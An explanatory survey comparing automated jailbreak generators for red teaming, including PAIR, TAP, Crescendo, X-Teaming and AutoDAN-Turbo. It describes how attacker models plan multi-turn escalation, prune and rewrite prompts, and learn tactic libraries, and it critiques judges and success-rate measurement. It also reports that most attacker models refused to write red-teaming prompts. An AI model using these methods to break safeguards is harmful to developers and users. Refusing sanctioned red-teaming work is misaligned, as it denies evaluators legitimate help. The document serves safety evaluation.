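# Automated jailbreak generators that plan or combine known tactics, compared with systems that write attack code

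## The parts of an automated jailbreak generator

An automated jailbreak generator uses one language model to search for prompts that make another language model break its safety rules. Researchers have built such systems since 2023, mainly for red teaming, which means attacking a system on behalf of its developers or evaluators to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. For example, developers train chat models to refuse requests for working malware, and a jailbreak puts the same request in a form that the training did not prepare them for.

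Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that manual red teaming takes skilled staff and a lot of time, and that testers overlook some lines of attack. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) give scale as the main reason to automate. A general-purpose model will receive far more unusual requests than any team can think up, and its developer wants to find and fix failures before release.

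### The attack loop

A run starts from a test request, a short description of something the target model (the model under attack) should refuse to do. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to make the target comply. A judge, which may be another language model or a simple rule, then decides whether the target's answer counts as harmful compliance. If it does not, the prompt, the answer and the judge's score go back to the attacker model, which writes the next prompt. The loop ends at the first success or when the query budget runs out. This budget is the number of calls to the target that the researchers allow for each request.

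Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put the goal in one line:

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1, \quad R \sim q_T(P)$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $R$ the answer, and $q_T(P)$ the distribution from which the target draws its answers to $P$. The setting is black-box, meaning the attacker can send $P$ and read $R$ but has no access to the target's weights or probabilities. GCG, the best-known alternative in 2023, computes gradients from the target's weights to build a string of tokens that usually makes no sense to a reader. It therefore cannot directly attack a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Chao and colleagues allowed GCG about 256,000 queries per request.

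### Judges and success rates

The judge is the least reliable part of the loop. Chao and colleagues tested six candidate judges on 100 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority vote 88% of the time, but it flagged 16% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, flagged 7% of the harmless cases but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard because they considered undercounting the safer error, so their published success rates are probably too low.

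Newer judge models still disagree about which answers are harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used one fast scorer to steer each attack, then had five judge models from different vendors reread the answers it flagged, counting a jailbreak only if four of the five agreed. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged answers in a campaign against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 93.8% in one against Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Over the same 6,840 attempts, the share rated harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5%, depending on the judge.

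It is risky to use the same judge to guide an attack and to count its successes. An attacker model that keeps revising its prompts to raise a judge's score will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues found several early papers that reported success on the same metric their attacks optimised.

The number most papers report is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test requests for which the judge records at least one success within the query budget. For $N$ requests and a budget of $B$ queries each,

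$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1\le k\le B} J(q_i, R_{i,k})$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th request, $R_{i,k}$ is the target's answer to the $k$-th prompt for it, and $J$ is 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that one success is enough. It also ties the result to the budget. Suppose each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working: the ASR would be 5% with one attempt per request and 99% with ninety. Real attempts are not independent, but more tries can never lower the figure.

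Some researchers calculate attack success rate (ASR) per attempt instead of per request, which can give a very different figure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports both counts for a different task, in which the attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads. One attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of attempts and compromised 30% of the task pairs. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They argue that an ASR estimates the probability of success for a given definition of harm, population of requests and set of conditions. Two ASRs help show which attack is better only if both are good estimates of comparable quantities. Different budgets or judges can therefore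 change which attack ranks first.

### HarmBench

Most of the systems that plan attacks or combine tactics take their test requests from HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues released it in February 2024, after counting at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with little overlap. Nobody had standardised the length of the answer that the target generates for the judge, although it could change the ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this length at 512 tokens.

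HarmBench contains 510 requests: 200 are short and self-contained, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 depend on an accompanying passage of background, and 110 include an image. They cover seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. The team had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote by hand requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They also checked whether a search engine would work just as well. Ten minutes of searching turned up answers to about half of a sample from two older benchmarks, but to none of the sampled HarmBench requests that came with background. Researchers can tune an attack on 100 validation requests and report results on the other 410.

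HarmBench has its own judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, and a separate text-matching check for copyright. An attack succeeds if the target tries to comply, even if, for example, the program it writes does not run. This separates the target's safety training from its competence. A HarmBench success therefore shows that the target failed to refuse, but not that its answer would help anyone do harm.

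When the team ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, every attack did poorly on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a model family, size did not affect robustness. The models and test requests are now old. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) note in *AUTORISE* concerns that fixed benchmarks of this kind become saturated and that their test requests leak into training data.

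### PAIR and TAP

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues published in October 2023, adds very little to the attack loop. The attacker model's standing instructions include the test request and some examples. Before each new prompt, the attacker writes a short assessment of how well the last one worked. It has the full history of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

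PAIR ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel, each for at most three rounds, for a budget of 90 queries. It used many short exchanges rather than a few long ones because most successes came on the first or second query. Past 50 rounds, the attacker model tended to repeat itself. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from starting afresh, and less from feedback than its design would suggest. An ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes) supports this. Removing the written assessment lowered success against the open model Vicuna from 93% to 87%, while removing the examples lowered it to 76%. The first drop may be noise, since PAIR's default version scored 88% against Vicuna elsewhere in the same paper.

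On 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88%, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-4 on 48%, Llama 2 on 4% and Claude 2 on 0%.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, followed two months later. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, kept PAIR's loop and let it split. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of every prompt still in play.
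2. An evaluator model throws out variations that have drifted off the original request.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. The highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, and the system drops the others.

The TAP paper used four variations per prompt, kept at most ten prompts per round and stopped after ten rounds. With one variation and no pruning, TAP reduces to PAIR. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP and describes it as beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each step.

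On 50 requests, TAP broke GPT-4o for 94% with an average of 16 queries, against 78% and 40 queries for PAIR. Against Claude 3 Opus it reached 60% to PAIR's 24%, though there it needed about twice as many queries. Mehrotra and colleagues then took TAP apart, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Requests broken | Mean queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
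| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching accounts for most of the success, and pruning accounts for most of the efficiency. Pruning also improves success a little, because without it off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and leave no room for useful ones.

How efficient these methods appear depends on which model calls are counted. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran PAIR and TAP on HarmBench and counted every call to any language model, including the attacker and the evaluator. Both methods reached a 60% success rate against Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR with 26 calls and TAP with 762. Success rates are also hard to compare between papers. Mehrotra and colleagues list GCG at 54% against Llama 2, a figure they took from the PAIR paper, but the July 2024 revision of that paper lists GCG at 2% against the same model, on different requests and with a different judge.

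TAP and PAIR are now outdated, but evaluators still run them as baselines. Franco tried TAP on 7,826 requests in 2026 and confirmed jailbreaks for 8.5% of them against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. PAIR reached 7.7% against Opus 4.8 and, in an incomplete run, 4.7% against Fable 5. These figures are far below those from 2023, but Franco used a much smaller tree (three rounds, four prompts kept) and a stricter panel, so the drop overstates how much the models have improved. His figures also come from a single institute using its own tool, and the attacker model was different for Fable 5.1.

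### What a system can search over

PAIR and TAP vary the prompts they try, but their search procedure never changes. TAP branches and prunes the same way on every request and keeps no information from earlier ones.

Gautam and colleagues sort attack methods by what they vary: tokens, prompts, written descriptions of strategies, or (in their own system, AutoRISE) executable code. Their scheme has no place for systems that outline a whole conversation in advance. Treating tokens and prompts together as wording, and adding plans, gives four levels:

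- Wording. The system rewrites the text of a prompt, as PAIR and TAP do.
- Tactics. A tactic is a reusable way of framing or transforming a request. The system picks, combines or invents tactics and leaves the sentences to the attacker model. If tactic A meets a refusal, the next attempt might join tactic B to tactic D. AutoDAN-Turbo, Rainbow Teaming, WildTeaming and h4rm3l belong here, and so, for the most part, does AutoRedTeamer, which chooses among attack methods stored as runnable code.
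- Plans. The system decides before the first message how a conversation should proceed turn by turn, and may revise that outline when the target resists. X-Teaming works this way.
- Programs. A model writes or edits the code that produces the prompts and controls how the system tries and revises them. EvoSynth and AutoRISE are examples.

These parts overlap. PAIR's standing instructions come in three versions, each built around one tactic, and against Vicuna one version alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks. So even a search over wording depends on tactics that its designers chose beforehand. A program can contain plans, tactics and wording, and it can also change the order of steps or route different requests through different steps. Gautam and colleagues argue that earlier systems lack this flexibility, since in all of them the researchers wrote the pipeline once and left it fixed.

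Is searching over programs fundamentally different from searching over wording, tactics or plans? Or is code mostly another way to reach combinations of tactics that the earlier methods could already find?

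## Planning a multi-turn attack

PAIR and TAP start a new conversation for every prompt. A multi-turn attack sends its messages in one conversation, so the target processes each message along with the earlier ones and its own replies.

### Why a conversation offers more room

An attacker with seven tactics has seven ways to frame a single prompt. Over five messages, with one tactic per message, it has $7^5 = 16{,}807$ possible sequences. It can also split a request across messages so that none looks harmful by itself, and read each answer before choosing the next message.

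*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduces Crescendo, an attack that opens with a harmless question related to the attacker's goal and escalates in small steps, each building on the target's last answer. The three Microsoft researchers measured how much the earlier messages matter by removing parts of a three-message conversation that had led Llama 2 70B to break a mild rule against swearing. They estimated compliance from the probability that the answer would open with a word of agreement rather than a refusal.

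After both earlier messages, the last one succeeded 99.9% of the time. Without the opening message, that fell to 17.3%. When the last message followed the same two messages but stated the request outright instead of referring back to the model's own text, success fell below 1%. The team also restored the target's previous answer one sentence at a time, and compliance rose as the text grew. It still rose when they left out the most influential sentence, so the accumulated context seems to matter more than any one phrase. The experiment covered only one mild task on one model from 2023.

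Some defences that work well on single prompts do much worse against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test of automated Crescendo on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that modifies the model's internals. A scoring model counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful. Earlier work had found an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks on models with this defence. The figures come from separate studies, and the scoring models did not always follow the researchers' definition of success, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

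### Deciding before or during the conversation

Multi-turn attacks differ in how much is planned before the first message. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by whether the strategy is static or comes from the target's replies. It helps to classify the outline and the wording separately, because a system can fix one in advance and decide the other during the conversation.

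ActorBreaker, which many papers cite under its earlier name ActorAttack, fixes both. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) have the attacker model list "actors" connected with the test request, which may be people or things such as books. The attacker starts from one actor, works out a chain of topics leading to the request, and writes a message for each step, predicting the target's answers instead of contacting it. Ren and colleagues reason that models trained on similar data will answer in similar ways, so one script should work on many targets. If the predictions are wrong, an optional step lets the system reword a refused message or start a new conversation.

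Crescendo sets only the pattern of escalation in advance. In the automated version, GPT-4 writes each message based on the target's last answer, a summary of the earlier ones and the judge's scores. If the target refuses, the system deletes the refused message from the target's conversation, keeps a record of the refusal for the attacker model and tries another message, up to ten times.

In ten runs on each of 50 requests, automated Crescendo jailbroke GPT-4 at least once for 98% of the requests and Gemini Pro for all of them. Its average success rate per run was 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. In the same test on GPT-4, PAIR succeeded at least once for 76% of the requests and averaged 40% per run.

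GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) plans each step during the conversation instead of following an outline. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave a general-purpose model seven tactics and prompted it to reason about the target's latest response, the available tactics and the next step. On JailbreakBench, GOAT succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. A request counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked.

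| System | Outline before the first message | When it writes the messages | Response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | A chain of topics for each actor | In advance, against predicted answers | Optional rewording or restart |
| Crescendo | Only a general pattern of escalation | After each answer | Deletes the exchange and rephrases |
| GOAT | None | After each answer | Chooses the next tactic |
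| X-Teaming | Several detailed plans | After each answer | May rewrite the message or extend the plan |

Reacting to the target does not guarantee a better attack. In Ren and colleagues' HarmBench comparison, ActorBreaker had an average success rate of 77.7% across six models, compared with 49.3% for Crescendo. Against OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, ActorBreaker succeeded on 60% of requests and Crescendo on 14%. Part of ActorBreaker's advantage may come from variety, since it had three conversations per request, each starting from a different actor. Against GPT-4o, no single type of actor succeeded on more than 52% of requests, while the full system reached 84.5%.

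### The roles in X-Teaming

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses four separate roles to plan and hold a conversation. In the main experiments, GPT-4o was the planner and verifier, and Qwen2.5 32B, a smaller open model, was the attacker and prompt optimizer.

| Role | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The test request and any plans already written | Ten plans at a time, each with a persona, a context, an approach and an outline of turns |
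| Attacker | The current step of the plan, the conversation so far and its scores | The next message |
| Verifier | The test request and the target's latest answer | A score from 1 (refusal or irrelevance) to 5 (full compliance), with a reason |
| Prompt optimizer | A message that lowered the score, the verifier's reason and the conversation | A rewritten message |

The planner writes five sets of ten plans, reading the earlier sets before each new one to avoid repetition. By default, the system then picks ten of the fifty plans at random and tries each in a conversation of at most seven turns.

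The attacker's next step depends on the verifier's score for each turn. Suppose that step 1 of plan A scores 2 and step 2 scores 3. The score has not fallen, so the attacker moves on. Step 3 scores 2, so the optimizer rewrites that message. The new version scores 3, which is enough to continue, and the attack succeeds when step 4 scores 5. It takes five turns, because the rewritten message counts as a turn.

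The optimizer uses TextGrad, a technique for improving text through written criticism. A model critiques the message that fell short and suggests changes, which the system uses to revise it. X-Teaming allows four rewrites per step by default. If none recovers the previous score, the system keeps the best attempt in its history and moves to the next step.

If the plan runs out of steps before any answer scores 5 and turns remain, the planner reads the conversation and adds more steps. It may change the approach, but it keeps the persona, the context and the existing steps.

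### Where the process fails

X-Teaming calls its optimizer when the score falls, so a target that refuses everything would never trigger it. Such a target scores 1 every time, and the published algorithm sets the starting score at 0, so the first refusal counts as progress and each later one as no change. The attacker would work through the whole plan without any rewrites. The optimizer can therefore help when a conversation was going well and then slipped, but not when it never made progress. In that case, X-Teaming depends on having another plan to try.

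Rewriting a message also uses up turns. The original and four rewrites take five of the seven, so one difficult step can leave too few for the rest of the plan.

The attack depends on the verifier, whose score triggers the optimizer, informs the planner's extensions, ends the attack and supplies the published success rate. Mazeika and colleagues had criticised earlier papers for this arrangement. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues gave the results some support by checking GPT-4o's verdicts against those of HarmBench's own judge, and found 84.5% agreement on average. Agreement with Llama Guard 3 was 69.1%.

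X-Teaming also carries nothing over from one plan or test request to the next. The planner writes all fifty plans before the first conversation, so the failure of one plan doesn't change the others.

### X-Teaming's results

The table gives success rates on HarmBench's test requests. ActorAttack's figures are those listed in the X-Teaming paper. The last column gives the average number of plans X-Teaming needed for each request on which it succeeded.

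| Target model | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Plans per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.1% | 68.6% | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (larger budget) | 96.2% | not listed | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on ActorAttack conversations | 91.8% | 21.4% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 42.1% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.5% | 79.0% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.9% | 85.5% | 2.1 |
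| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (larger budget) | 67.9% | 66.5% | 11.0 |

All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Successful attacks took about four turns. Cybercrime requests were the easiest, with 100% success on all but one target in the table. Misinformation and a general category of harmful content were harder, and X-Teaming succeeded on fewer than half of the requests in each category against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

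The two Claude rows are not comparable with the others because X-Teaming raised its limits for these models to 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites. These limits allow up to 500 messages to the target per request, compared with 70 by default and 15 in ActorBreaker's standard set-up of three conversations with at most five messages each. X-Teaming's lead of 1.4 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore came with a far higher message limit.

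Even that lead depends on the figure used for ActorAttack. Ren and colleagues report 78.5% against the same model, well above both numbers in the table. The X-Teaming paper cites their work under an earlier title, so its lower figure for ActorAttack may come from an earlier version. Crescendo's results against GPT-4o also differ, with 46% in the X-Teaming paper and 62% in the ActorBreaker paper.

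The Llama 3 8B model trained on ActorAttack conversations resisted ActorAttack, but X-Teaming jailbroke it slightly more often than it jailbroke the ordinary version. The training seems to have taught the model to recognise one style of conversation. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues then used X-Teaming to build a broader set of training conversations.

The researchers also measured how varied the attacks were. For each request, they converted ten random plans to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared every pair. A score near 1 means that two texts have little in common. The plans averaged 0.702 for X-Teaming and 0.278 for ActorAttack. The researchers also compared three successful attack messages for each of 40 requests, and these averaged 0.466 for X-Teaming and 0.288 for ActorAttack.

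The comparison of plans somewhat favours X-Teaming. Its plans consist of a persona, a context and an approach, and its planner is instructed to vary them, while ActorAttack's equivalent is an actor's name and relation to the request. The embedding score would also count two plans as different if they shared very few words but relied on the same tactic. The message scores compare the same kind of text from both systems, and the difference there is smaller. Neither score measures how many separate weaknesses an attack finds in a target.

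### What the ablations measure

The team ran its ablations on the Llama 3 8B model trained on ActorAttack conversations, using HarmBench's validation requests and changing one setting at a time.

| Setting changed | Held constant | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | Seven turns, no optimizer | 70.7% with 10 plans, 97.6% with 40, no further gain with 50 |
| Number of turns | Ten plans, no optimizer | 19.5% with 2 turns, 92.7% with 8, 87.8% with 10 |
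| Rewrites allowed | Ten plans, seven turns | 70.7% with none, 92.7% with 1, 97.6% with 2, 90.2% with 3 or 4 |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 requests, where each request counts for 2.4 points. The drop from two rewrites to four amounts to three requests. On the same model and requests, the default settings reach 90.2% here and 95.1% elsewhere in the paper, which suggests that differences of about five points can arise by chance.

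The figures for turns look even less stable. Ten plans of seven turns without the optimizer scored 70.7% in the other two experiments, yet eight turns scored 92.7%. Either the eighth turn adds 22 points or results vary a great deal between runs. Even so, it is clear that two turns are far too few, and that more plans and one or two rewrites each help substantially.

Using the optimizer seems more efficient than adding plans. Forty plans without it and ten plans with two rewrites both reached 97.6%, but the forty plans allow up to 280 messages to the target and the ten plans only 70, because rewrites count towards the turn limit. This is also the paper's best evidence that adapting to the target's answers helps, because the optimizer works from the verifier's comments on those answers.

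None of the three experiments removes the plans. A fair test would compare the system with a version that converses without plans, as GOAT does, but has the same attacker, verifier, optimizer and number of messages. Without that comparison, the gain from adding plans could come from planning itself or, as with PAIR, largely from more fresh starts.

### Targets with added protection

X-Teaming's tests used models without extra safeguards. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of X-Teaming against models with one added safeguard, a standing instruction listing the kinds of request to refuse. (The two papers have different lead authors who share the surname Rahman.) The *ATTCK-R* tests allowed eight turns and kept X-Teaming's default of ten plans.

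X-Teaming averaged 67.2% across eight open models. On JailbreakBench requests, its results ranged from 41% against Llama 3.1 8B to 83% against Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The team did not run X-Teaming on unprotected targets, so it is unknown how much the protection lowered its average. They did run that comparison for GALA, an earlier attack that also combines an overall plan with turn-by-turn changes, and its average fell from 89.6% without protection to 60.8% with it. X-Teaming's average may have fallen by a similar amount, but its 2025 results cannot be used to check this because the target models and the criterion for success were different.

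The team's own system, ATTCK-R, averaged 70.6%. It keeps a written summary of the conversation's current state, stores tactics from earlier runs for reuse, and can return to a promising point in a failed conversation instead of starting again.

ATTCK-R's lead over X-Teaming is too small to matter much. The eight JailbreakBench scores listed for X-Teaming average 67.9%, not 67.2%, which reduces the gap from 3.4 points to 2.7. That is close to the judge error of about 2.5 points that Rahman, Rohde and colleagues estimate. They describe the judging inconsistently, writing in one appendix that they kept X-Teaming's GPT-4o verifier and counted scores of 4 as well as 5 as successes, and in another that they used the same judge for every method. ATTCK-R also uses more tokens per successful attack, about 75,400 against 46,400 for X-Teaming.

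With the same protection in place, ATTCK-R jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the most recent target in the study, on 61% of JailbreakBench requests and 60% of HarmBench requests. The team did not try X-Teaming on GPT-5.5. They also tested only this one form of protection, whereas commercial services usually add filters and monitoring.

Most of the models the team tried as attackers refused to write attack prompts, even when the instructions described the work as red teaming. Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of 100 requests, depending on the target. Only the Qwen3 family complied consistently, so the results may not carry over to stronger attacker models.

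ATTCK-R's ablations come closer than X-Teaming's to measuring what a plan contributes. Replacing GALA's planning with ATTCK-R's more detailed version raised average success from 60.8% to 63.8%, a gain barely larger than the judging error. Adding the stored tactics and the ability to return to an earlier point raised it to 70.6%, mostly because of the stored tactics.

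## Learning a library of tactics from past attempts

AutoDAN-Turbo, released in October 2024, is the best-known system that stores tactics from earlier runs for reuse, as ATTCK-R does. Its tactic library contains written descriptions of tactics drawn from its own attempts.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo fills its library

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a tactic as any text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt, regardless of its content or why it works.

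The system needs an attacker model, a target, a scorer that rates each answer on a scale up to 10, and a summarizer model that describes tactics in words. It stops working on a request when an answer scores 8.5 or after 150 attempts.

Learning starts with a warm-up on 50 requests. The library is empty, so the attacker may use any tactic. The system logs every prompt, answer and score, then draws random pairs of attempts on the same request. If one scored higher, the summarizer compares them and writes a name and a one-sentence definition for what changed. It also reads the existing entries so it can reuse one instead of adding a duplicate. The higher-scoring prompt goes into the library as an example.

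The system then makes five passes over 400 HarmBench requests. The attacker now receives tactics from the library, and the system compares each attempt with the one just before it. Whenever the score rises, the system can add an entry to the library.

Each recorded gain comes from one pair of attempts on one request. The two prompts may differ in several ways, so the summarizer may name a difference that did not cause the gain. Liu and colleagues had five people match 20 prompts to tactic names. With Gemma 7B, a small Google model, as the summarizer, agreement reached 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The names therefore fit the prompts fairly well, but the test did not measure whether the named tactics caused the gains.

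### Retrieval by the target's answer

AutoDAN-Turbo looks up tactics using the target's latest answer. It indexes each tactic by an embedding of the answer the target gave before that tactic raised the score. If the latest answer is similar to that earlier one, the same tactic may work again.

Write $e_m$ for the stored embedding of entry $m$, $g_m$ for its gain in score, and $E(R)$ for the embedding of the target's latest answer $R$. Retrieval has two steps:

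$$N(R) = \text{the } 2k \text{ entries with the highest } \mathrm{sim}(E(R), e_m)$$

$$\Gamma(R) = \text{the } k \text{ entries in } N(R) \text{ with the highest } g_m$$

Suppose the library holds six tactics and $k = 2$:

| Tactic | Similarity to the latest answer | Gain in score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 2 | Among the four nearest, then dropped |
| B | 0.88 | 6 | Kept |
| C | 0.85 | 1 | Among the four nearest, then dropped |
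| D | 0.80 | 4 | Kept |
| E | 0.60 | 9 | Never considered |
| F | 0.55 | 3 | Never considered |

Tactic E has the largest gain in the library, but it followed a different kind of answer, so the system rules it out before comparing gains.

The best gain then determines which tactics the attacker sees. If it is above 5, the attacker receives only the tactic with that gain, which here is B. If B's gain had been 4.5, the attacker would have received both B and D and been allowed to combine them. If no gain reaches 2, the system tells the attacker to avoid the retrieved tactics and try something new. The first attempt on each request uses no stored tactic, because there is no answer yet to base the lookup on.

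Ranking by gain can place a tactic that fell short above one that succeeded. Raising a score from 1 to 7 counts as a gain of 6, although the attack is still below 8.5, while raising a score from 7 to 9 passes that threshold but counts as only 2. Similarity is less useful if a target refuses everything in the same few words, because the stored answers will look almost identical and give little help in choosing a tactic.

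Recording the exact size of each gain seems to help a little at most. Liu and colleagues tried a version in which the scorer recorded only whether an answer was better than the last, and the system broke ties among the improving tactics at random. With 20 queries per request, success fell from 38.8% to 34.4% against Llama 3 70B and from 34.2% to 33.9% against Gemma 7B. The paper reports no experiment that runs the same attacker with an empty library or with randomly chosen entries, which would show how much the library and the lookup contribute.

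### AutoDAN-Turbo's results

With Llama 3 70B as attacker and summarizer, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4-1106-turbo, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. It averaged 57.7% across eight targets. The next best method, Rainbow Teaming, averaged 33.1% using eight tactics that its designers chose in advance. AutoDAN-Turbo's abstract reports this lead of 24.6 percentage points as a relative improvement of 74.3%.

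The average covers a wide range of success rates. The rate against Llama 2 7B was only 34.3%. With Gemma 7B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 3.0% against Claude 2, lower than the 4.8% listed for PAIR. All of these targets are now old models.

AutoDAN-Turbo's measurement is sounder than X-Teaming's in one respect, because Gemma 7B steered the attacks and HarmBench's own judge counted the successes. The choice of requests is a bigger problem, because AutoDAN-Turbo made five learning passes over the same HarmBench requests it was later tested on. Each library entry includes an example prompt, so during the test the attacker could receive a prompt that had already worked on the same request. Liu and colleagues partly address this with a test on requests from other datasets. Success dropped by less than 4%, so the library evidently holds more than memorised solutions.

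They also tested whether a library transfers between models. They used Llama 2 7B to build a library of 21 tactics, then changed the attacker and target models. The table compares those results with the main ones, for which Llama 3 70B had built its own library.

| Target | Llama 2 7B attacker, 21 tactics | Llama 3 70B attacker, same 21 tactics | Llama 3 70B attacker, library updated to 30–34 tactics | Llama 3 70B attacker, its own 56 tactics |
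|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 33.4% | 34.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.3% | 58.8% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 64.0% |

Tactics learned with one small model remain usable against larger ones, but the attacker matters more than the number of tactics. Giving the same 21 tactics to a stronger attacker added 6 to 18 points, while updating the library added 1 to 3. Llama 2 7B found no new tactics when Liu and colleagues let it keep learning on other targets.

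### What the library costs

Once the library was built, AutoDAN-Turbo's successful attacks took an average of 6.7 queries to the target with Gemma 7B as the attacker, against 52.6 for PAIR and 51.7 for TAP. These averages exclude failed attacks. If every failed request used its full allowance of 150 queries, AutoDAN-Turbo would average about 69 queries per request and PAIR about 126, so PAIR would use about twice as many queries, rather than nearly eight times as many.

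Building the library takes far more queries. Five passes over 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts each, allow as many as 300,000 queries to the target, on top of the warm-up. Liu and colleagues tracked success during learning up to 50,000 queries, or 125 per request. Depending on the target, AutoDAN-Turbo had succeeded on 6% to 20% of requests after 10 queries per request, and on 35% to 66% after 125. PAIR and TAP had stopped improving by 25 queries per request. This is good evidence that AutoDAN-Turbo makes better use of a large number of queries than PAIR and TAP do.

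The figures at 125 queries are identical to the later test results for all seven targets that appear in both tables. The two tables may therefore report the same measurement, although the paper describes the test as a separate run with the library frozen.

The method also needs computing resources for the other models. Using Llama 3 70B takes about 140 GB of graphics memory, and Liu and colleagues describe the need to load several models as the method's limitation. They suggest loading a finished library instead, which makes much more sense for an evaluator who attacks many targets than for one who attacks a single model once.

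### The claim to start from scratch

Liu and colleagues write that AutoDAN-Turbo discovers tactics "from scratch, without any human intervention or predefined scopes". The library does start empty, but the models that fill it already have knowledge from their training.

By 2024, jailbreak tactics had been circulating on forums and in papers for more than a year, and the attacker models had been trained on large amounts of web text. When prompted to use any tactic it can imagine, such a model can reproduce a published one. The attacker's instructions also include a request for persuasion methods, which steers the search toward them from the start.

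The summarizer gets more direct help from its instructions, which list 40 persuasion techniques by name and say it can use those names where they fit. PAP, an earlier attack that the AutoDAN-Turbo paper uses as a baseline, was built on 40 persuasion techniques devised by people. The paper's first page shows a tactic, presented as the system's own development, that combines two techniques from the summarizer's list.

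The system's search can stall before it finds useful tactics that have already been published. Liu and colleagues took seven human-designed tactics from academic papers and added them either at the start or after 3,000 iterations in which the system had found nothing new. Against GPT-4-1106-turbo, with Llama 3 70B as the attacker, success rose from 88.5% to 90.2% with the early addition and to 93.4% with the late one. The late addition also expanded the library from 56 tactics to 70, so the seven added tactics led to seven more.

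With Gemma 7B as the attacker, the reported success rate in the same experiment rises from 73.8% to 81.9%, but the starting rate in the main results is 83.8%. If 83.8% is correct, the human-designed tactics lowered success slightly.

"From scratch" therefore describes the library fairly but is misleading about the knowledge behind it. The system learns which tactics work after which answers and combines them without anyone having to write a list of attacks, which is useful to a red team. The paper doesn't show that the system invents tactics, because it doesn't compare the library's entries with what was published before the models' training ended.

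### RedAgent's open use of published tactics

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published *RedAgent* three months before AutoDAN-Turbo and openly gave their system known tactics. They used GPT-4 to extract 45 tactics, each with a type, a description and an example, from technical reports and jailbreaks shared online. RedAgent's long-term memory also stores the system's successful attempts, tagged with details such as the request and its category, and a short-term memory holds notes on the last few attempts.

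A planner model reads this memory and selects a tactic. After a failure, it can return to the original goal, change the tactic, reword the prompt, or resend the same prompt in case the refusal was due to chance. The planner and attacker were both GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 judged the answers and wrote the notes.

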